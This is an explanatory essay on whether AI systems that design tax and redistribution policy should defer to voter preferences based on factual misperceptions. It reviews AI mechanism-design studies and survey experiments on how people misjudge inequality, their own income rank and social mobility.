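# Should AI-designed policy defer to preferences built on factual misperceptions?

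## What does it mean for an AI to design policy from people's preferences?

Policy design by artificial intelligence (AI) uses machine-learning systems to work out taxes, benefits or other public rules. It grew out of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to bring about a chosen result. Some systems learn from how people vote, and others maximise a measure of social welfare that their designers specified. A policy based on the public's preferences also reflects the public's factual mistakes. The designer must decide whether to follow a preference that rests on a mistake, correct it, or go back to the people who hold it.

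Redistribution is the clearest example. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to draft an income tax that gives residents what they want, and the system starts by surveying them. One resident asks for a flat rate of 25%, with the revenue shared equally. She believes that the richest tenth receive 30% of all income, and she wants to reduce their share to 25%. In fact, they receive 45%, so the rate she asked for would leave the country much less equal than she intended. Reducing their share to 25% would take more than twice that rate, and she might well protest. These numbers are hypothetical, but surveys find that voters often misjudge how unequal their country is.

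Her choice of a 25% tax is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says she wants or votes for, given her current beliefs. The less unequal country is her *aim*, the outcome she wants, as distinct from the policy she thinks will achieve it. Her belief about the richest tenth is a *misperception*, a factual belief that can be checked and is wrong by the best available evidence.

### Learning a policy from votes

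DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made an early attempt to learn redistribution from votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to invent a rule for sharing money that a majority of players would vote for.

Four people play a ten-round game. In each round one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same sum, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" pays it out according to some rule. If the rule is an equal split, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin (1.6 divided by four). Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in, and contributions do fall over the rounds.

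The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. *Strict egalitarian* splits the money equally among the players. *Libertarian* returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. *Liberal egalitarian* pays each player according to the fraction of her coins she contributed, so a player who puts in 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as one who puts in 10 out of 10.

Training the system on live players would have cost too much, so the team built simulated ones. They trained neural networks on the play of roughly 4,000 earlier participants until the networks could predict how many coins a person would contribute next. They simulated votes with a simple formula drawn from pilot games, in which the more a rule paid a player relative to her starting coins, compared with the rival rule, the more likely she was to vote for it. The team then used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided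 by a reward) to train another network to propose payouts that would win as many of these simulated votes as possible. New human players tried the result, and the team used their data to update the simulated players before repeating the cycle.

The resulting rule resembles liberal egalitarianism with a penalty for low contributions. It rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

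In the main test, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and under one rival, then voted on which to play again for more money. The AI's rule took 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last margin was small, and it disappeared where inequality was greatest. When the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rule got 47.4%, a shortfall from 50% that chance could easily produce. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them for each vote they won. The AI beat them with 62.4% of the votes.

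One comparison in the study is relevant to tax policy generally. The team trained a second AI rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, using no human data on how people contribute. Where endowments were unequal, that rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. However, 57.2% of people preferred the original rule. Under the second rule, the richest player quickly stopped contributing, and everyone ended up poorer, including the players the rule favoured.

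These voters had very little room for factual error. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reproduces the screen players saw after each round, which showed, in numbers and bars, how many coins each of the four kept and contributed. Adding the two gives that player's endowment, which never changed during the session. The screen also showed what everyone earned before and after the referee stepped in. Before voting, each player had seen thirty rounds of these results, ten of them under each rule on the ballot, so nobody had to guess how rich the head player was or what a rule would do to contributions. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have voted differently based only on a verbal description of the rules.

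The simulated voters had even less room for error, because their formula contains a player's own payout but nobody else's. No belief about the distribution of coins, true or false, could affect their votes. This was a reasonable simplification of how the humans behaved, because when players answered questions after voting, the best predictor of their vote by far was which referee they thought would make them individually better off.

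A national tax differs on each count, since no taxpayer sees everyone's income on a screen and hardly anyone has lived for long under two rival tax codes. The vote shares are therefore good evidence that a machine can find a popular rule when voters know what they are voting on, but they don't show what it would find otherwise. A system rewarded for winning votes will learn to favor whatever policies win them, even if voters prefer those policies because of a misperception.

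Later versions rely on votes even more. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes a successor that starts from a random payout rule. People vote between two versions of the rule, the system retrains on their votes, and after about seven cycles it beats strong human-designed rules. This approach is attractive because researchers no longer need intuitions about what a good rule looks like. But when voters are badly informed, those intuitions might have been one of the few remaining checks on their mistakes.

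### Maximising a welfare formula

The alternative is to skip the vote and tell the machine what counts as a good society. Economists have done this with pencil and paper for decades, and the usual benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In its simplest form, the best tax rate on the next dollar of income, at a given income level, is

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

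Here *e* measures how strongly people cut their taxable income when taxes rise, *a* describes how quickly high incomes thin out above that level, and *G* is the weight the planner gives to an extra dollar for people above it. If *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.25, a planner who sees no value in an extra dollar for the rich (*G* = 0) sets a rate of 67%, and one who values it at half (*G* = 0.5) sets 50%. Researchers can, at least in principle, estimate *a* and *e* from data, but someone has to choose *G*, because it is a value judgement.

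The first prominent machine version was the AI Economist of Zheng and colleagues (2022), in which simulated workers learn to earn and a simulated planner learns to tax them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI Economist matched Saez in a simple one-step economy and beat it in a small virtual world with four workers, by 8% on total utility and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. The survey adds that such rankings depend on the chosen welfare function. A policy that ranks well can also be one that nobody would vote for. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the AI Economist set rates above 50% for every income level, with the highest, up to 80%, on lower incomes.

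Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since taken over both roles. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers, each prompted with an age, a job and an outlook on taxes, and given a skill level drawn from US census data. The workers chose their hours. A planner running on the same small language model proposed rates for seven tax brackets, then repeatedly revised them using the welfare score recorded after the workers had adjusted. The score was the sum of each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income, so a worker on $20,000 counted ten times as much as one on $200,000. This weighting is a defensible way to favour the poor, but the researchers chose it.

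Compared with actual US federal rates, the planner raised this score by 93% and a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%, so the Saez-style score was about a tenth higher. The paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez, but in the detailed results Saez scores higher, both here and in a simpler test with three brackets. The comparison was a little uneven, since the Saez-style schedules came from refining the language model's own solution. Either way, the planner got most of the available gain without being given the formula.

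People's beliefs can still affect a welfare formula. In one version of the simulation, workers lose utility when they are dissatisfied with the tax system, and the language model judges their satisfaction from their described character. One character, an entrepreneur, feels that government spends tax money inefficiently. If that feeling led the model to judge the entrepreneur dissatisfied, the welfare score would fall, and the planner would have a reason to accommodate the entrepreneur whether or not the government was wasteful. Karten and colleagues also had the simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

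*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) went further in leaving the public out. It simulated 50 households over 120 months and scored each tax system by equality multiplied by productivity. Its language-model planner did about as well as the Saez and US federal schedules for the first 40 months and then pulled ahead of both, though the Saez schedule kept inflation lower. I would not read much into the lead over Saez, because his formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so there is no particular reason to expect it to win on equality times productivity. The planner's prompt matters more here. It lists incomes, wealth and past tax rates, then asks for rates that build "a society that you consider best", and the planner never receives any household's view of a good society.

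Formula-driven design avoids voters' misperceptions because it doesn't consult voters. The values come from the designers or, with TaxAgent, partly from the language model's training. A government that wanted the public to choose the weights would have to ask people how much inequality they accept, and their answers would depend in part on how much inequality they think exists.

### How far governments use AI in policy work

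No government designs its tax code this way. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep making the decisions. Tacchetti and colleagues say the field is at the proof-of-concept stage.

Governments' actual use of AI is more mundane. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed its members' governments. According to its report, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 countries use AI to support policymaking, and 31 use it for internal processes. Thirteen use generative AI to help draft policy documents, and 15 use it to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. A British tool called Parlex, for instance, searches the parliamentary record so that officials can see what parliamentarians think before a policy reaches them. The survey data cover 2023 and 2024 and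 leave out Germany and the United States, so they probably understate present use. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI will make US federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

Even summarising documents involves choices that shape policy. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of using software to analyse 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so people have to make that choice.

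AI is also starting to process citizens' preferences. StratML, a site that republishes organisations' plans, summarises another 2026 OECD report, on 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. Researchers are testing more ambitious uses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict which of two proposals a citizen would prefer, and the predictions were more accurate for people who were younger, more liberal and more educated. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped to allocate a budget for AI safety. The experiment compared deliberating directly with AI agents, having an agent deliberate on the participant's behalf, and giving input to a single AI system that reasoned alone. People changed their policy views under every process, but changed them more when they deliberated directly than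 when an agent stood in for them. So the result can depend on whether the system records preferences before or after the discussion.

Policymakers also act on factual mistakes. Gilbert (2026), drawing on experience inside the British government, recalls in *How AI can transform policymaking* policies that rested on a minister's misunderstanding, which nobody present had the standing or the incentive to correct. In April 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents" because, it said, soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no poll that had asked the public about this. The same problem can arise when officials overrule a mistaken public by claiming to know what it would want.

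### The aim and the belief inside a tax rate

The resident in the opening case gave the ministry a single number, and a little algebra shows what went into it. Suppose the government taxes all income at rate *t* and shares the revenue equally. Let *b* be the share of income that the top tenth receive before tax. They keep (1 − *t*)*b* of it, and since they are a tenth of the population they get back a tenth of the revenue. Their share after tax is

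(1 − *t*)*b* + 0.10*t*

A voter who wants that share to be *s* sets the expression equal to *s* and solves for the tax rate:

*t* = (*b* − *s*) / (*b* − 0.10)

In the formula, *s* is her aim, and the rest reflects what she believes. With *s* = 25% and a belief that *b* = 30%, she asks for 5/20, or 25%. If *b* is actually 45%, the same aim requires 20/35, or 57%. Learning the truth might also change her aim. She may decide that bringing the top tenth from 45% to 25% is too drastic and settle for 35%, in which case she asks for 10/35, or 29%.

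| What she believes the top tenth receive before tax | What she wants them to have after tax | Tax rate she asks for | What they would really have after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 45% | 25% | 57% | 25% |
| 45% | 35% | 29% | 35% |

All the numbers are invented, and the model leaves out people's reactions to the tax, which is a large omission. In the DeepMind game, a rule that looked ideal for the majority failed because of how the head player reacted to it. A real voter also has beliefs about such reactions, and they may be just as mistaken as her belief about the top tenth. The model still shows how much the voter's preferred tax rate can depend on her belief about one fact. When she believes the top tenth's share is near 30%, each percentage point of error changes the rate she asks for by nearly four points. If she had believed that the top tenth already received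 25%, she would have asked for no tax, and a survey would have recorded her as an opponent of redistribution.

This example also shows that a preferred tax rate doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. Imagine another resident who asks for 25% because he thinks it wrong for the state to take more than a quarter of what anyone earns. He may be as mistaken about the top tenth as she is, but his request doesn't depend on that figure. A system that records only the two rates will treat these people as identical. To tell them apart, it has to ask what each believes and is trying to achieve.

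An *informed preference* is what a person would prefer if someone corrected their false beliefs relevant to the choice. For the first resident, that is 57% if her aim survives the correction and 29% if it shifts as described above, and the definition does not determine which. A *laundered preference* is one that a designer still counts after filtering out mistaken or morally improper preferences. Laundering might discard her request for 25% because it rests on an error. It might also discard a well-informed wish to keep benefits from an ethnic minority, which correcting facts would not change.

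The ministry's system has four options. It can defer to her stated preference despite the error, which gives her the 25% tax and leaves the top tenth with 36% of income. It can correct the belief, keep her aim and set the tax at 57%, assuming she still wants the same outcome at a much higher rate. It can inform her, ask again and accept her answer, whether that is 29%, 57% or still 25%. Or, since informing a whole country is slow and expensive, it can estimate what she would have answered, using a statistical model or a language model playing her part, and set a rate she never asked for.

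## How wrong are voters about inequality?

The resident who thinks the top tenth receive 30% of income is wrong about the level of inequality. Voters can also misjudge their own rank, and so whether they would gain or lose money from a tax. They can also misjudge social mobility, the chance that a poor person or her children will become richer. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026) sort the research this way in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* The distinction matters for policy because each error distorts voters' preferred tax rates differently.

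### The level of inequality

The best-known measurement comes from Norton and Ariely's *Building a Better America* (2011), which surveyed 5,522 Americans in December 2005. The survey defined wealth as everything a person owns minus debts. It asked what percentage of the country's wealth each fifth of the population held, from the richest to the poorest, and what percentage each fifth ought to hold. On average, respondents guessed that the richest fifth held 59% and said it should hold 32%. It actually held about 84%. Reaching their ideal would therefore have required cutting the richest fifth's share by 52 percentage points, rather than the 27 implied by their guess.

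Rich and poor respondents, men and women, and Bush and Kerry voters all wanted a more equal distribution than the one they believed existed. In a separate task, respondents chose between unlabelled pie charts, imagining that they would be assigned a place in each society at random. About 92% preferred a chart based on Sweden to one showing the United States. However, the Swedish chart showed income and the American one showed wealth, which is more concentrated than income in almost every country, including Sweden. The result is therefore better evidence that respondents prefer moderate inequality than that they would prefer to live in Sweden.

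In *Misperceiving Inequality* (2018), Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman analysed a survey question that used diagrams instead of percentages. Respondents in 40 countries chose which of five diagrams looked most like their own country. The diagrams ranged from a small elite above a mass of poor people to a society with most people near the top. Respondents picked the one that best matched the income data 29% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The diagrams show no incomes, so deciding which one is right takes some judgement, but Gimpelson and Treisman found similar ignorance using other surveys and measures.

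"Misperceiving Inequality" reports that demand for redistribution rises with the inequality people perceive and has little to do with actual inequality. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way. Someone who already wants higher taxes on the rich may be more willing to describe her country as a small elite above a mass of poor people. Correcting people's perceptions often doesn't change their demand for redistribution.

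Reviewers often say that people underestimate inequality. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *What do people value in equality?*, call this finding well established, and Das Progressive Zentrum's *Germans significantly underestimate unequal distribution of income and wealth* reports the same for Germany. In Switzerland, however, people overestimate inequality. Henkel, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs about inequality and the nature of support for redistribution*, asked 1,031 Swiss residents what share of the country's income the top 1% receive. The average answer was 54%, compared with the finance ministry's figure of 12%, and 94% of the sample guessed too high.

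Six months earlier, the Swiss respondents had divided real money between themselves and a stranger. Henkel and colleagues used those choices to sort them into people who dislike inequality, people who help the worse off but won't pay to bring down the better off, and people who are mostly selfish. All three groups overestimated the top share to a similar degree. So people don't seem to make this error to justify their values, which is an encouraging sign that it could be corrected without changing their aims.

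It is less clear that the Swiss *believe* the top 1% receive half of all income. Survey respondents first chose one of ten brackets (0–10%, 11–20% and so on) and then gave an exact number within it. Random answers would average about 50% and be too high almost nine times in ten. The actual results are similar, which is good evidence that people don't know the figure but weaker evidence that they hold a definite false belief that shapes their views on tax. If a voter has never thought about the share of the top 1%, her preferred tax rate may not depend on it.

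### One's own rank

A voter who cares mainly about her own position needs a different fact. Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, set out a simple model in which a flat tax pays for an equal grant to everyone. The tax rate a person wants is then proportional to

(average income − own income) / average income

The rate she wants depends on what she thinks the average income is. Suppose she earns $30,000 and the true average is $40,000, so her income is 25% below average. If she thinks the average is $33,000, she puts the gap at 9% and asks for little more than a third of the rate she would otherwise want. She can make this mistake even if she knows her own income exactly.

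Most surveys of perceived rank rely on self-reported incomes, but Hvidberg and colleagues could check them against tax records. They invited 50,100 Danes in their late forties through the government's secure mail system and linked 9,415 usable responses to the records. Respondents knew quite a lot. About 70% came within 10% of their own income, and 45% came within 10% of the median income for people born in the same year.

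People in the lower half of the distribution, though, placed themselves too high, and people in the upper half placed themselves too low. Hvidberg and colleagues call this pattern "center bias" and trace it to beliefs about other people's incomes. Lower earners underestimated what others earned, and higher earners overestimated it. Members of the top 5% overestimated its income threshold by half.

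This pattern seems to reflect at least some real bias. People at the very bottom can only overestimate their rank and people at the very top can only underestimate it, which can skew the average answers even without bias. If that were the whole explanation, the median person at each rank would still place herself correctly, but in the Danish data the medians are off in the same way as the averages. The pattern also holds among people who reported their own income accurately.

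People misjudged their rank more in some groups than in others. Those at the 20th percentile in their sector of work placed themselves above the 40th, while those at the 20th percentile in their municipality placed themselves around the 30th. Danes also found income differences within their sector, and among people with the same education, more unfair than inequality in general, so they were worst informed about the inequalities they objected to most. The sample was somewhat richer than the population, but reweighting it did not change the main results.

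Denmark may be a favourable case because it is small and fairly equal. Hvidberg and colleagues cite a survey in Buenos Aires in which only 15% of people placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution, when random guessing would give 10%. They also cite a Swedish survey in which 86% of people underestimated their rank, so people do not always err toward the middle.

One theory is that inequality makes people worse at judging their own position because it separates rich and poor into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs, so that each group sees mostly people like themselves. *Knowing one's place?* (2026) tested this on 31,368 people in 29 countries. It compared each person's tenth of the income distribution with the step they chose on a ten-step ladder of social status, and counted a gap of two or more steps as an error. Such gaps were more common in countries where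 the top tenth had a larger share of income, with a correlation of 0.6.

The theory's detailed predictions were less accurate. It implies that poor people overestimate their position more in unequal countries, but their answers were more accurate there, while richer people underestimated their position more. The ladder is also a poor test of factual knowledge. People use it to rate their standing in society, which depends partly on education and occupation, so a badly paid teacher who chooses the seventh step may not be mistaken. Researchers use it because most international surveys don't include a question about income rank.

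Voters' errors about their own income rank can make them more or less supportive of redistribution. A poor person who thinks she is in the middle may oppose a benefit that would raise her income, and a rich person who thinks the same may support a tax on "the rich" without realising that she will pay it.

### Social mobility

There is less evidence on mobility, and it varies more by country. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso asked people in the United States and four European countries how many children from the poorest fifth of families end up in each income fifth as adults. Americans thought about 12% reach the top fifth, when about 8% do. Europeans were too pessimistic about their own countries. Grimalda and colleagues report that poorer people tend to overestimate mobility more than richer people do.

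Economists have long suspected that such optimism makes poor voters oppose redistribution, because people who expect to be rich also expect to pay for it. The surveys that Grimalda and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether this happens. Optimism can also make inequality seem fairer. Where people believe that anyone can rise, they tolerate more inequality, perhaps because they hold the poor responsible for staying poor.

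This makes mobility harder for a policy designer to handle than the income share of the top tenth. Correcting a belief about that share changes how much tax a given aim requires, while correcting a belief about mobility may change the aim itself by changing what a person thinks the poor deserve. Beliefs about mobility are also partly forecasts. The records describe people who have already grown up, so what happened to children born in 1980 does not contradict a parent's hopes for a child born this year.

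### How the question shapes the answer

All these measurements depend on people being able to turn what they know into the number a survey asks for. Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, doubted that they can. To answer Norton and Ariely's question, a respondent has to add up the wealth of millions of households and divide it by the national total. Eriksson and Simpson suspected that people instead start from an equal split, 20% for each fifth, and adjust it a little. So they asked their own respondents both the percentage question and the average wealth, in dollars, of a household in each fifth. The two questions are logically equivalent, since the ratio between the top and bottom fifths must be the same in both.

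When asked in percentages, people estimated that the top fifth had about 20 times the wealth of the bottom fifth. When asked in dollars, they typically answered $1,500,000 for the top fifth and $1,000 for the bottom fifth, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. The true ratio is around 1,000 to 1. The ratio people considered ideal also changed, from 4 to 1 in percentages to 50 to 1 in dollars.

Eriksson and Simpson also asked about teachers' salaries, which differ little, and visits to web pages, which differ enormously. When people answered in percentages, the ratios for every subject fell between 5 to 1 and 21 to 1. When people answered in dollars or visits, the ratios were 2.4 to 1 for teachers and around 1,000 to 1 for web pages. This is the most damaging result for the percentage question, because it shows that the answers barely reflect the difference between a very equal distribution and a very unequal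 one.

The dollar question has its own weaknesses. When Eriksson and Simpson repeated it with 300 new respondents, the typical answers were $1,500,000 and $6,000, a ratio of 250 to 1. The bottom fifth own almost nothing, so a small change in the answer about them changes the ratio enormously. Somebody who correctly gave the top fifth 84% but gave the bottom fifth 3% would score 28 to 1 and look badly misinformed. Eriksson and Simpson also told these respondents about the mismatch between the formats and asked which ratio better reflected their beliefs. About 70% chose 1,500 to 1 over 20 to 1, but those were the only options.

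In their reply, *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, Norton and Ariely (2013) conceded that the dollar answers come closer to the truth, though they called neither format accurate. They pointed out that under both formats, people want less inequality than they perceive. That seems right, so a designer can learn from these surveys which direction people want policy to move. But setting a tax schedule also requires a number, and the 32% figure changes with the format.

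Research on how people estimate proportions suggests a more general explanation. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis (2018), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argued that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their answer towards the middle, so they overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, tested this on about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries. The tendency explained much of the error, and people made the same mistakes about politically neutral proportions, such as the share of Americans who own a washing machine.

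These studies concern the sizes of groups, so applying their model to shares of income or wealth is an extrapolation. The model uses odds, which are a share divided by the remainder. A share of 84% has odds of 84/16, or 5.25, and an equal fifth has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Suppose a respondent's information implies the correct figure of 84%, but she is unsure and gives it the same weight as an equal split. Her answer then has odds equal to the square root of 5.25 × 0.25, about 1.15, which is a share of 53%. The average answer in Norton and Ariely's survey was 59%, which suggests that hedging alone could produce an error as large as the one they found.

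Hedging towards 50%, the midpoint of the scale, could also explain why Americans seem to underestimate inequality and the Swiss seem to overestimate it. The correct answer to the American question is a large number and the correct answer to the Swiss question is a small one, so hedging lowers American estimates and raises Swiss ones. But it can't explain the whole Swiss error. With equal weight on the truth and on 50%, the same calculation turns 12% into 27%, and no amount of hedging towards 50% would produce the Swiss average of 54%.

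An AI system that puts survey answers straight into a tax formula would treat them all as beliefs. It would do better to ask about the same fact in more than one format and to ask how sure people are. It could also ask about incomes people actually encounter, since the Danes were fairly accurate about what a typical person their own age earns.

### When economists disagree about the facts

To call voters mistaken, we also need to know the truth, and economists disagree about the most politically charged number in this field, the share of income that goes to the top 1%. The best-known estimates of top US incomes come from *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez (whose tax formula served as the benchmark for the AI planners) and Gabriel Zucman. The World Inequality Database uses their approach. Its figures, cited by Henkel and colleagues, show the top 1%'s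 share before tax rising from 10.4% in 1980 to 19.1% in 2020. Grimalda and colleagues, using the same database, report that the share after tax rose from 8% to 14.9% in 2023.

Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, also start from tax records but reach a much lower figure. They estimate that the top 1% received about 14% of income before tax and 9% after tax in 2019, and they find that the after-tax share has changed little since the early 1960s.

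The two teams differ mainly over income that never appears on a tax return, which is a large part of the national total. Business owners, for example, underreport their profits. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign the missing profits roughly in proportion to the profits people report, which gives much of the money to the rich. Auten and Splinter rely on random tax audits and assign more of it to people with lower incomes. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that this method assigns too little untaxed income to the rich. Better data on tax evasion could settle that part of the dispute.

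Other parts are matters of convention. An after-tax figure that covers all national income has to assign public spending to somebody, including military spending, and there is no fact about how much of that belongs to the top 1%. Wealth raises a similar problem. Norton and Ariely left future state pensions out of their definition, and they acknowledge that a respondent who had the safety net in mind might give a different estimate.

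The gap is large enough to matter for policy. Under the flat tax with equal grants from the opening example, a voter who wants the top 1% to end up with 10% of income needs a tax rate of (*b* − 10) / (*b* − 1), where *b* is the top 1%'s percentage share before tax. That rate is 50% if *b* is 19 and 31% if *b* is 14. The tax set by a system that "corrects" her belief will therefore differ by 19 points depending on which economists its designers trust, so somebody has to decide who chooses the estimate.

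Some errors are clear. If an American gave the average Swiss answer, 54%, both teams would say it was far too high, and the same aim would lead her to ask for a tax of 83%. An answer of 16% falls between the two pre-tax estimates, so there are no good grounds for overriding it. An answer of 9% is harder to judge. It matches Auten and Splinter's after-tax figure but is less than half of the World Inequality Database's pre-tax figure, so the system would first have to ask the voter whether she meant income before or after tax.

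## Do voters want different policies once the facts are corrected?

If the resident who asked for a 25% tax had known that the richest tenth receive 45% of income, and her aim had stayed the same, she would have asked for 57%. Economists use *correction experiments* to test whether real voters react this way. They survey a large sample, tell a randomly chosen part of it the true figure, and ask everyone the same policy questions.

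Since people are randomly assigned to see the figure or not, the two groups should start with similar views on average. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference. The correlation between perceived inequality and demand for redistribution can't show causation.

A correction experiment measures the effect of telling people a fact, whether or not they take it in. It measures that effect only for groups, because nobody answers the questions both with and without the information. Suppose support for a tax is five percentage points higher in the informed group. The information may have led 5% of people to switch to supporting the tax, or it may have led 20% to switch to supporting it and 15% to turn against it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases or show which individuals would have changed their minds.

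### Learning one's own rank

*Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) reports the Buenos Aires survey in which only 15% of people placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution. Interviewers visited 1,100 households in 2009 and asked each respondent how many of Argentina's 10 million households had a lower income than theirs. In the treatment group, the interviewer then read out the researchers' estimate next to the respondent's and pointed out any error. On average, people in the poorest fifth had placed themselves about three tenths too high, and people in the richest fifth about three tenths too low.

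People who had overestimated their rank wanted more redistribution after the correction than similar people in the control group. Those who had underestimated it did not change their views. Self-interest alone can explain the first result but not the second, because it would lead people who learn they are richer than they thought to want less redistribution. Cruces and colleagues point out that generosity may offset self-interest, so the experiment shows only their net effect.

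Correcting people's beliefs about their income rank moved mainly poorer people leftward in Buenos Aires, but *Richer (and Holier) than Thou?* (Karadja, Mollerstrom and Seim, 2017) found the reverse pattern in Sweden. Most Swedes had underestimated their rank, and those who learned they were richer than they thought wanted less redistribution. The shift came from people who already leaned right and tended to see taxes as harmful to the economy and success as the result of effort.

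### Learning how unequal the country is

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports the most thorough attempt to change minds about inequality itself. The researchers recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 3,741 finished the survey. People in the treatment group typed in their income and saw how many households earned more or less. They also saw what they would have earned if all incomes had grown equally since 1980, and a chart in which the economy grew faster when top tax rates were high. A final slide explained that the estate tax, a federal tax on property left at death, affected only the largest 0.1% of estates.

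| Survey answer | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the top 1% | 30% | +1 point |
| Government is trustworthy at least most of the time | 16% | −3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |

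People became much more worried about inequality but, apart from the estate tax, hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. Support for food stamps did not rise significantly, and neither did the share planning to vote Democrat. The effects were small even though the researchers chose material that they expected to move opinion. The growth chart, for instance, showed a raw correlation, which is weak evidence about what a tax rise would do. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country. In the treatment group 20% dropped out, against 9% of the control group, but those who finished were similar in both.

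The original slide behind the estate tax result did more than state a fact. It showed a mansion and suggested that the tax helps to level the playing field. In a follow-up with 1,777 people, Kuziemko and colleagues tested this slide on its own against a plain version of four sentences. Support for raising the tax was 21% in the control group, 29 points higher with the mansion slide and 11 points higher with the plain text. The share of people who could say how many estates pay the tax rose from 12% to about 44% with the mansion slide and about 50% with the plain text, so better knowledge of the figure can't account for the extra 18 points of support. Estimates of informed preferences should start from the 11 points, because the rest came from imagery and argument.

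Among people who learned the figure, the shift was probably larger than 11 points. The plain text raised the share who knew the answer by about 37.5 points. If only those people changed their minds, support among them rose by roughly 29 points (10.9 divided by 0.375). That estimate is probably too high, since others may have moved closer to the truth without picking the exact answer.

The effect also partly lasted. A month after one round of the original survey, the researchers questioned 145 of the participants again, and the effect on estate tax support had fallen from 34 points to 20. The paper's introduction describes the effect as "virtually unchanged", which overstates how well it lasted, but 20 points is still a lot for a single slide that people had seen a month earlier.

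### Left and right respond to different facts

In *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution*, Hoy, Page and colleagues (2025) surveyed 9,323 people in Australia, France, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They told one treatment group how many times more the chief executive of a listed company earns than the average full-time worker, and told another the ratio between wages near the top and wages near the bottom. Americans thought chief executives earned 18 times as much as the average worker, when the true figure was 269.

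Across the whole sample, the information had almost no effect on policy views, but it did change the views of people who placed themselves on the far right on economic policy. Without the information, only 26% of this group supported policies to give poor children better opportunities even if taxes rose. The information raised that share by 15.6 percentage points, and it raised the tax rate the group wanted for the top 1% by about three percentage points. When Hoy and colleagues asked 100 experts to predict the results, most expected the far right to respond least.

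This finding rests on about 600 people across six countries, since the reported effects imply that about 7% of respondents were on the far right. The researchers had planned to compare five political groups, and they focused on the far right because the effects appeared there. They calculated their margins of error with a method that tends to overstate precision when there are only six countries. Still, the effect appeared on many questions, and an earlier single-country study by Hoy, Russell and Merdikawati (2024) showed a similar pattern. Hoy and colleagues acknowledge that far-right respondents may simply react more to any information, including facts that would count against redistribution.

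Information about social mobility changed policy preferences on the left instead. *The Polarization of Reality* (Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, 2020) summarises an experiment by Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso, whose 2018 survey found Americans too optimistic about poor children's chances of reaching the top. The treatment group saw that poor children have little chance of rising and that rich children tend to stay rich. Left-wing and right-wing respondents both became more pessimistic about mobility, but only left-wing respondents wanted more redistribution. The researchers attribute this difference to right-wing respondents seeing government as part of the problem.

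Left-wing Americans thought that 37% of children born in the poorest fifth stay there, when about 33% do, so they were already too pessimistic on this point. The treatment's uniformly gloomy message could push that belief further from the truth, even while it corrected their optimism about reaching the top fifth.

### What the experiments show together

*Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* (Ciani and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis for the OECD, pooled 84 treatments from 36 studies. Information had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions of inequality and their concern about it, but a rather small one on their demand for redistribution. When people were told their actual rank, those who had overestimated it wanted more redistribution and those who had underestimated it wanted less, though both shifts were small on average.

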